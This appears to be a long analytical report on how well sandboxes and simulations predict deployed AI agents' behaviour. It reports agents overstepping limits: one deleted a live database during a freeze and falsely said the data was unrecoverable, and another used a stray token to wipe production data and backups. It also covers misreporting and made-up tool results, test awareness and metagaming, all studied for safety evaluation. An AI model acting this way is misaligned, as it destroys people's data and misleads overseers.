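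In AgentRobustBench, the repeated call would earn full credit, while an agent that first looked up earlier refunds would score zero, because the scoring program accepts only the original call. There is no service behind the error message, so nothing records whether the first call took effect. Some tasks involve changes, such as adding a lunch to a calendar, where a repeat could create two entries. In two of the six messages, the error is that the tool's reply was malformed or in the wrong format, which suggests that the call had reached the tool.

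A simple scoring rule shows when repeating the call blindly is a bad bet. Give the agent 1 point if the customer gets the refund once, 0 if the customer gets nothing, and −c if the customer gets it twice. Let p be the probability that the first request went through. Stopping after the timeout is worth p on average, and repeating the request is worth (1 − p) − cp. Repeating is better only if

```
p < 1 / (2 + c)
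```

If a duplicate refund costs eight times what a correct refund is worth, the agent should stop once p exceeds 10%. But the benchmark's rule favours repeating the refund at every value of p.

Repeating a command is less risky for many robot controllers because their commands specify a target. A robot told twice to "hold the knee at 40 degrees" ends up in the same position as one told once, whereas a second request to pay $35 makes the provider pay another $35.

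In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a sandbox that simulates six services, including billing and email, and records what really happened. It can return the same timeout whether a request never ran, succeeded or is still in progress. Li tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked the service's records before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs.

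Checking did not help when the first request was still in progress. The records did not show it yet, so the agents sent it again, and the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. If the first request never ran, an agent that always finishes the task must eventually send it again. If the first request is just slow and takes effect after that point, the agent has seen the same thing up to then, so it still sends the request again and the customer gets paid twice.

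Waiting longer before checking reduces the risk of duplicates. However, when Li randomised the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, allowing an hour for the first request still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li's simulated services accepted a key for every action, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key.

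Agents can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an unnecessary second one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time.

These results bear on Liu and colleagues' suggestion that training should reward an agent for completing a task after a tool fails. If the training environment checks only that a later call succeeded, it rewards the agent for paying account 4471 twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, argue that evaluators should also measure whether the agent reached the final state safely. *RetryBench* offers one way to do this. It replays each decision in every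 hidden situation that fits what the agent saw, so an agent gets no credit for a retry that was safe only by luck.

A developer could train agents the same way by randomising whether a payment went through before each timeout and penalising duplicate payments. The developer would still have to decide how often the payment should go through. For the retailer's provider, that figure could come from the provider's transaction records, but not from Li's services, which are simulated.

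## How well sandbox results predict live behaviour

A developer can find out how well a sandbox predicts live behaviour only by comparing its results with live ones. Roboticists have two standard ways to compare a simulator with a real robot. They can run several policies on both and check whether the policies that score higher in simulation also score higher on the robot. They can also replay the actions from one recorded real run in the simulator and measure how far the simulated run diverges from the real one.

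### The correlation coefficient

The sim-to-real correlation coefficient measures how closely simulated and real scores follow each other:

```
SRCC = Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)  /  √( Σ (x_i − x̄)² · Σ (y_i − ȳ)² )
```

Here x_i and y_i are the i-th policy's scores in simulation and in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line. A value near 0 means simulated scores do not help predict real ones, and a negative value means policies that score higher in simulation tend to score lower in reality.

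Suppose the retailer has three versions of its agent, which score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 in the sandbox and 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60 live. The sandbox scores differ from their average by −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the live scores by −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The top of the fraction is 0.01 and the bottom is 0.02, so the coefficient is 0.5. If the live scores were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the coefficient would be 1, even though every version would score 0.30 lower live than in the sandbox. A high coefficient therefore helps the retailer choose between versions, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

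### Nine policies in a scanned room

The coefficient comes from *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), a study of robot navigation. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three layouts, scanned each in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They used nine policies to steer a small wheeled robot between points in the room, and ran the same policies between the same points in the simulator. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated results took less than a minute to compute.

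The team started with nearly the same simulator settings as a 2019 navigation competition. Almost every policy reached its goal nearly every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely, so the coefficient for success was 0.18. Much of this mismatch came from the simulator exploitation described earlier, in which simulated robots slide along walls that would stop a real one. On a measure that rewards both success and short routes, one policy trained with sliding scored 0.80 out of 1 in simulation, 0.44 in simulation with sliding turned off, and 0.58 on the real robot.

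Kadian and colleagues then tried each combination of sliding on or off with 11 levels of random motor error, and kept the one with the highest coefficients:

| Measure | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Coefficient for success and short routes | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The simulator best predicted the real robot's behaviour with no sliding and no motor error. Real motors do make errors, but adding simulated errors to make the simulator more realistic made its predictions worse. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of those errors was inaccurate.

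The improved figures are probably too high, because the team chose the best of 22 combinations and measured it on the same nine policies in the same room. Even without that selection, a coefficient of 0.844 measured on nine policies is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.97.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Later robotics studies have found both very high and very low correlation coefficients between simulated and real results. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a coefficient of −0.475 between real robot results and a general benchmark, and 0.895 between real results and simulations that matched the real tasks. Even a well-regarded benchmark therefore needs to be checked against the task at hand.

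The coefficient also depends on the mix of tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, but much less certain figures for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials. In *X2Real* (2026), the coefficient for success was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. In the same study, one policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but did it differently in simulation than in reality. If the retailer's agent took different steps to close accounts in the sandbox and live, similar success rates would be a poor guide to which mistakes it might make live.

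The formula captures only straight-line relationships, as *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) points out. It becomes unstable when the policies perform about equally well in reality, according to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). One alternative is to correlate the rankings instead of the scores. Another, mean maximum rank violation, penalises each wrong ranking by how much the two policies differ in reality. In the retailer's example, the sandbox ranked the third version above the second, which scored 0.10 higher live. If the second version had scored 0.95 live instead of 0.70, the rankings would be the same, but the penalty for that error would rise from 0.10 to 0.35.

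### Replaying a recorded run

Offline replay error uses a single real run. An engineer starts the simulator in the state where the real run began, repeats the recorded actions and compares the states after each one:

```
E_replay = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ s_t(sim) − s_t(real) ‖²
```

T is the number of steps, and the squared term is the distance between the simulated and real states at step t. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this measure when new trials on the robot would be too expensive or dangerous.

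In an example live run for the retailer, the agent looks up account 4471, refunds it, closes it and emails the owner. After each call, the retailer records three facts as 0 or 1: whether the refund has settled, whether the account is open and whether the email has gone out. The live refund stays pending throughout, but the sandbox settles it at once. One of the sandbox's three facts is therefore wrong after the second, third and fourth calls, and the replay error is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

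During replay, the simulator receives the recorded actions regardless of what it returns. This tests the sandbox along the path the agent took live, but does not show how the agent would have responded to the sandbox's own replies.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) replayed 897 real runs of three robot tasks, and the simulator reproduced the success or failure of 765 of them (85%). In one task, pushing a T-shaped block, 17 of 80 real successes failed in simulation, and one of 112 real failures succeeded. The researchers suspect that small errors in friction and starting position caused these mismatches.

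In *R2S-Eval* (2026), shifting an object's starting position slightly could change when the robot touched it and make a successful run fail when replayed in the simulator. The researchers therefore tried up to eight starting positions, within a centimetre of the estimated one along each axis, until the replay succeeded. This corrects for measurement errors, but it also gives the simulator up to eight chances to reproduce a success. Similarly, if the retailer's copy of an account were one cent short, a refund of the full balance would fail.

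### What agents would need

To calculate the correlation coefficient for agents, the retailer would have to give several versions of its agent the same kind of work in the sandbox and on live accounts, and score both by the same rule. Running bad versions live would best show whether the sandbox can detect them, but the retailer wouldn't want them refunding real customers. If it runs only the versions that did well in the sandbox, their scores may be too close together for a stable coefficient. The retailer also can't reset live accounts after each run, so each version would work on different accounts.

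Replay requires no new live actions, but the retailer would need a copy of its database from before the run and after each call, along with the payment provider's record of every refund. MCP-Persona, which replayed single recorded calls, had to reconstruct some data of this kind. The retailer would also have to decide how serious each error is, because in an unweighted count, a wrong message ID matters as much as a wrong bank balance.

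### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI already has records of how its earlier models behaved with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
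2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model checks each response for known kinds, and the share of responses with each kind becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same checks on real conversations with the new model show how accurate the forecast was.

In this simulation, the new model chooses its own response to an old situation, whereas offline replay repeats old actions. The simulation normally stops after that response, so it does not show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating further turns made little difference to the forecasts.

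The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and coding agents. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or unhealthy interactions, such as harassment and emotional dependence, and nine involve misaligned actions, such as inventing a tool's results.

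The researchers first registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, which protects against fitting the forecasts to the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Forecasts and outcomes

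In the best-known result, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes (92%) in the rate of misbehaviour, across nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases. A change counted as large if the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, predicted the direction of seven (54%). Over all the tracked categories, the simulation's success rate was 84%.

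Only four of the 13 changes belong to the GPT-5.4 forecast, although the simulation got all four right. On the 14 smaller changes in the same set, the simulation was right eight times and the existing test nine times, only slightly more than the seven expected from guessing.

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and model. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes. A forecaster who assumed that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 would have got about 0.87.

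A selection of the figures, in cases per 100,000 responses, shows how uneven the forecasts were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
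| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for misstated tool results was close to the actual rate, which had tripled. But the simulation predicted that made-up facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth.

The team had registered three hypotheses. The first was that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same. They scored each forecast by

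```
L(p) = − [ k log p + (1 − k) log(1 − p) ]
```

where p is the forecast rate and k the share of responses in which the behaviour occurred. Lower is better, and the score penalises a forecast heavily if it gives a low rate to something that turns out to be common. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results do not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The large errors on made-up facts and calculator hacking more than cancelled out the success with tool results.

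Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the simple assumption that rates stay the same. The simulation's estimate was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

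The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat estimates from OpenAI's existing test. It did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so it does not count the result as confirmation. The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of responses. The audit found none, which supports the hypothesis if the audit would have detected any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

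### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's audit would have found it before release if the method had been in use. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 21 times higher. Reusing the GPT-5.2 rate as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of three.

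To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new responses in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations matched live use, any difference had to come from the test environment or from chance. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team mainly blames differences between the software that generated the test responses and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since addressed them.

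Large misses were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 responses would be about 7 or 15. But a developer cannot tell whether a given forecast is typical or another 21-fold miss.

The choice of conversations had a smaller effect. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Tests with WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Outside auditors could therefore learn something useful without access to OpenAI's records, at least for ordinary chat.

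### Whether the model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is probably being tested may behave better than it would in live use. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read whole conversations and label each as a test or not. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for any thoughts about how people might monitor or grade it, which they call metagaming.

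| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The classifier often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were testing the model themselves or wanted help with schoolwork.

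Using real conversations makes a test much harder to recognise. But these figures come from ordinary chat, where everything before the new response is real. A tool sandbox has to keep generating replies as the agent works, and any of them could show the agent that it is being tested.

### Simulating the tools

Coding agents may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of the calls change files or contact other services. Letting an unreleased model repeat this work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave it four aids:

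1. It can read the original session. If the new model makes a call that the old one also made, it can return the same reply, including any temporary failure.
2. It has the program code as it was at the time, inside a container, and can run commands there that need no outside service.
3. It can search a database of past tool calls and replies from other sessions.
4. It has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what they currently contain.

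The first aid becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different route from the old one.

To test realism, the researchers gave a GPT-5.4 discriminator one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tool simulator was also based on GPT-5.4, so the two models may make some of the same errors about how tools behave, as an emulator and its judge may.

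The team also ran GPT-5.4 in simulated versions of its own sessions. According to OpenAI, the rates of misaligned behaviour in simulation were just about within the margin of error of the real rates. This is better evidence than the discriminator's result because it compares the behaviour being forecast.

### Realistic text and real consequences

If a discriminator cannot tell simulated transcripts from real ones, that shows only that the simulated text is realistic. For example, a retailer's payment provider might refuse 1% of refunds, while the simulator always replies "refund accepted". In 99% of comparisons, the real and simulated replies are identical, so the discriminator has to guess and is wrong half the time. In the other 1%, it correctly picks the refusal as real. The simulator's reply therefore passes for the real one 49.5% of the time, the same figure as in OpenAI's test, although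 the simulator never produces a refusal.

The simulator's text may also be correct while the consequences of the agent's action remain unknown. If an agent deletes a folder in the container, the tool simulator can check that the folder is gone. If the agent tells a live service to delete a customer's records, the simulator can look up the records but cannot delete them, so any output about what else would stop working is a guess. OpenAI's forecasts mostly avoid this problem because they count kinds of behaviour, not the resulting damage. An attempt to delete records counts as misbehaviour whether or not a backup exists, but a retailer using the same agent would need to know about the backup to estimate the harm.

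### Events too rare to forecast

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

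That helps only if the old conversations include the kind of situation that causes the failure. People may ask a more capable model to do things that nobody asked its predecessor to do, and the old conversations would lack those requests, just as the retailer's sandbox lacked the two disputed estates.

### A simulated shop and a real one

OpenAI compared simulated and real behaviour for the same models. A looser comparison is possible for an agent that runs a small shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders goods by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies from the web. A formula calculates daily sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. GPT-4o also estimates how strongly buyers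 react to each product's price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The only human participant reached $844 in one run. Net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and only one of Claude's five runs ended with more than $500 in cash. Results varied widely, and in its worst runs Claude sold nothing. In one, it tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, declared the business closed and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the daily fee.

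Claude's developer, Anthropic, and the simulation's creator, Andon Labs, then had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop lost money. Claude turned down a $100 offer for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into giving many discounts and some free goods. At one point it claimed that it would deliver products in person.

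Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up with the same main title, describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as its chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

| | Vending-Bench | First phase | Second phase |
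|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Suppliers | Emulated by GPT-4o | Andon Labs posing as a wholesaler | Found through web research, with human approval of purchases |
| Customers | A sales formula | Anthropic staff, who could send messages | Anthropic staff in three cities, later also journalists |
| Result | Average net worth of $2,218 | Loss | Mostly positive margins |

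The simulation and the first real shop had different models, tools and customers, so the difference between the simulated profit and the real loss cannot be attributed to realism alone. The real shop was also partly staged, since its email tool could not send real emails and the customers enjoyed trying to make Claude misbehave. The second phase changed the models, instructions and tools together, so its better results do not show which change helped most.

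Still, the simulation did show in advance that an agent could become confused during a long run and act on events that had not happened. It could not have predicted the discounts, even with a more accurate sales formula, because its customers never talk to the agent.

The improvements only partly fixed this weakness. After the chief executive agent was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive also approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. Claude offered a member of staff a security job at $10 an hour, below the local minimum wage, and both agents were ready to sign an onion contract that US law forbids. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far".

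Both the real and simulated projects have continued to grow. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Vending-Bench 2, which *AutoVend* (2026) describes, covers a simulated year, and in a related version several agents compete. Competition tests something new, but it does not replace testing with customers who bargain.

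### The same agents on copied and live websites

A stronger comparison would use the same agents, tools and tasks in the sandbox and live. Websites suit this well because an agent can use the same browser on a real online shop and a copy of it. Researchers would run each task on both sites at about the same time, since real pages change, and apply the same test of success.

Suppose an agent attempts the same 200 tasks on a copy of a website and on the live site. It succeeds at 120 on both, at 30 only on the copy and at 10 only on the live site, and it fails at 40 on both. Its success rate is 75% on the copy and 65% on the live site. But 30 of its 150 successes on the copy, or 20%, were failures on the live site. This figure can't be calculated from the two success rates, so researchers need to report the results for each pair of runs.

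A study comparing sandbox and live results is limited by the tasks it includes. Researchers can let an agent search for shoes and add them to a basket on a live site as often as they like. If they leave out buying the shoes, cancelling an order or closing an account, they will learn least about the actions that most need sandbox testing.

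## Consequences the tool's reply does not show

When the retailer's agent closes account 4471, the tool replies "Account 4471 closed". The reply is correct, but it covers only one record, and closing an account can change many others. Suppose the owner bought her nephew a $50 gift card, and the retailer's system pays such cards out of the buyer's account. The card stops working when the account closes. The tool's reply doesn't mention the card, so the agent gets no information about the failure, and a tester can't find it in the agent's log.

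It helps to split the state into two parts, v and u. The first, v, is whatever the tools' replies reveal, such as the account's status and balance. The second, u, is everything else, including gift cards, backups and what other people know. If C is the cost of a state and a prime marks the state after the action a, then

```
live:      E[ C(v′, u′) | v, u, a ]
sandbox:   E[ C(v′, u)  | v, a ]
```

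Developers who build a sandbox from tool descriptions and recorded replies reproduce the part of the system's state that the replies show and leave the hidden part fixed or empty. Damage to the hidden part then does not lower the agent's score, even if every reply matches what the real tool would return.

A tool's reply can also indicate a change that never took place. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, one customer of the hosting company Railway, meirelon, reports that a volume (a virtual disk) was still there after the deletion command printed "deleted" and Railway's programming interface (API) returned "true". In April 2026, an agent's call deleted more than it should have for another Railway customer.

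### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

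SaaStr's team had not realised that the platform used a single database for development and live use. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

The 2026 case involved PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* before he knew whether the data would be recovered. By his account, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the product, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used that token to send Railway one request, which in nine seconds deleted the live database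 and the backups stored with it. Tom's Hardware reported the same sequence. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and adds that the company later recovered the data.

Replit's agent later wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's listed the rules it had broken. A language model generates such explanations after the event from the text of the conversation, so they are weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

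An ordinary container would have removed the fault in both cases. If testers had given Replit's agent its own database, it would have deleted test data and the next run would have started clean. If they had put PocketOS's staging task in a container without the stray token or a route to Railway, the agent could not have deleted anything that mattered. To reproduce the incidents, the tests would have needed the following:

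| Ingredient | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle that tempts the agent to improvise | Queries that return no data, during a freeze | A credential that does not match |
| A route to live data | A development connection that leads to the live database | A token in an unrelated file, with access to production |
| Deletion that works as it does live | Immediate loss, with a rollback function missing from the agent's documentation | Immediate loss through the API, although the website allows 48 hours to undo it |
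| Losses that the tester checks | Customer records as well as code | Backups, and the next day's bookings |

Tests for the first two rows are easy to build. A decoy token and a fake deletion service that logs requests would show whether an agent tries to use them. The other two rows matter for estimating the damage. Even a good test could miss the behaviour if it is rare, and neither case shows how often it occurs.

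### Backups and automatic triggers

PocketOS's backups were stored in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the agent's request named only the volume. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old.

The retailer's gift cards depend on an account in the same way. The description of the account-closing tool gives an emulator no basis for showing a gift card as cancelled. A container with the retailer's full database will cancel the card if the rule for doing so is stored in the database, and testers can find the change by comparing every table before and after the closure. A container with only the database will miss the cancellation if a separate service cancels cards when accounts close.

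Outside software adds triggers that the retailer did not write. According to the opinion piece *The World Has No Staging Environment* (tianpan.co), creating an invoice in the accounting program QuickBooks may send the customer an email, and changing one field in a sales system may start ten other processes. The request does not show these effects. The post also criticises "dry runs", in which a tool logs the request and returns a made-up "ok". A dry run shows only that the agent wrote a request, and every later step is based on an event that did not occur.

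Engineers would catch most of these dependencies with more work. An employee could close a few real accounts, with their owners' consent, while engineers record every system that receives a message. That record will include gift cards only if one of the accounts was used to buy one.

Documentation may not reliably replace such a trace. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions on the website. An emulator prompted with the page about the recovery period would have made PocketOS's deletion look harmless, while one prompted with the API page would have made the loss look final, even though Railway recovered PocketOS's data.

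Robot simulation has a similar problem. Suppose a cleaning robot unplugs a cord behind a cupboard. The simulator models the cord's weight and shape but not the current it carries, so the test doesn't show that the same action in the real building would cut power to a freezer.

### Effects that arrive later

The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of these customers.

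A refund can go wrong weeks after the agent issues it. Suppose the card on account 4471 expired last year. The payment provider accepts the refund, but the customer's bank rejects it three weeks later and the $35 returns to the retailer. By then the agent has closed the account, and a privacy program has erased the owner's details 14 days after the closure, as the retailer's rules require. The retailer now holds money it owes to somebody it can no longer identify, even though every reply the agent received was true.

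An emulated run normally ends with the agent's last message, so it doesn't show what happens in the third week. Testers can include the privacy program in a container, but they usually stop the container within minutes. They could catch the erasure by moving the container's clock forward and letting the program run. But they would have to write the bank's rejection themselves, which requires already knowing that banks reject refunds to expired cards.

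Physical systems also have slow effects. A motor that runs slightly too hot may work throughout a two-minute test and fail after an hour. A simulator can compute this heating faster than real time because heat follows known equations, but there are no such equations for how a bank handles an old card.

Undo periods make timing matter even more. After the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also take effect only after 48 hours. This safeguard gives people two days to notice a bad deletion, but a tester who inspects the system after an hour will find data recoverable that will no longer be recoverable on the third day. A sandbox score therefore has to count scheduled deletions as well as completed ones.

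### Volume, load and other users

Some actions are harmless once but cause damage when repeated 20,000 times. The email tool returns "sent" for each of the agent's messages, but after several thousand in an hour, the receiving mail services may start treating the retailer as a spammer and sending order confirmations for active customers to junk folders. No single call causes this, so testing the agent on one account at a time cannot reveal it. An agent that retries too often may have a similar effect, because an outside service may slow down every program that uses the company's key, according to tianpan.co.

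Other people also use the system while the agent works. Suppose the retailer has announced the closures in advance, and 2% of the 20,000 owners log in during the day and spend their balances. If the agent reads a balance and pays it out w hours later, the expected number of owners who spend the money in between is

```
20,000 × 0.02 × w / 24
```

An agent that handles one account at a time, with 40 seconds between reading the balance and paying, would average about 0.2 such cases per batch. An agent that first reads all the balances and then spends eight hours making the payments has an average gap of four hours and would average about 67. Both agents get the same score in a sandbox without other users.

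An emulator usually writes replies for one agent in one conversation, so no other customer competes with the agent unless the scenario includes one. In a container, testers have to add the other customers themselves. Engineers already do this when they load-test websites, and the same tools would expose the 67 conflicts. Those tools would not show how a mail service identifies spammers, because mail services keep their rules secret so spammers can't evade them.

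Robots wear out parts through motions that are each well within limits, and they get in each other's way. Ten delivery robots that each passed a test alone can keep nurses out of a hospital lift when they all use it at nine in the morning.

### Keys that open more than the test did

The agent found a token that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know that it also let the holder delete live data. He says every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab says instead that narrower tokens existed, some limited to one environment of a single project, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear, and that this token had access to everything in the account. They agree that the token could do much more than manage domains.

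An agent's real permissions include those of any credential it can find. If K is the set of credentials within its reach and P(k) the actions that credential k allows, then

```
A_live     =  union over k in K of  P(k)
A_untested =  A_live − A_test
```

where A_test is the set of actions that were possible in the sandbox. The retailer may intend its agent to have only a refund key and a login for the accounts table. If a colleague has left the finance department's key in a shared folder, the agent can also change where the retailer's income goes.

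A container built from a clean image misses this because it doesn't include a colleague's forgotten files. An emulator can mislead testers because it has no access to the real permissions and must infer from the description whether a call would succeed. If Crane had described his token as he understood it, for managing domains, an emulator following that description would have rejected the deletion, and the test would have shown a safeguard that did not exist.

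Engineering helps a great deal here, and most of it does not require an agent. The retailer can search its machines for stored keys, check what each key permits on each service, and revoke any access the task does not need. This is more reliable than testing whether the agent leaves a powerful key alone. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a method that lets the user choose the projects and uses tokens that expire quickly.

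A robot's electronic badge is the counterpart of a software agent's access permissions. If testers only drove the robot up and down one corridor with the doors locked, their results do not cover a robot whose badge opens the pharmacy.

### People who react

An emulated email tool returns "sent", and a container can store the message in a local mailbox, but nobody reads it. On the live system, some of the 20,000 owners will take the notice for a scam and report it to their banks. Others will reply with only some of the information the agent needs, and an owner's daughter may write that her father has died and ask who gets the money. Robot simulations have a similar limitation. Real pedestrians step aside, stop to take pictures or block the robot on purpose, whereas simulated pedestrians usually follow preset paths.

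Testers often have a language model play the user. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a joint exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea did this. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding staff or handling a refund, where the agents could access sensitive data but nobody was attacking. Each institute built its own test system and ran every agent ten times on every task. A fourth model played the user and also judged the results.

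Only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the institute and the set of tasks. In one task, a customer whose laptop is late presses the agent for the supplier's identity and prices, which are confidential. In Singapore's runs, two agents completed this task correctly every time but also broke at least one safety rule every time. A customer who politely accepted the first answer would have tested that weakness much less.

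In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the model simulating the user began acting as the agent. In one run, the agent had just arranged a meeting and emailed the attendees when the simulated user offered to do the job and asked where to find the notes. The institutes report that such conversations usually recovered within a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores.

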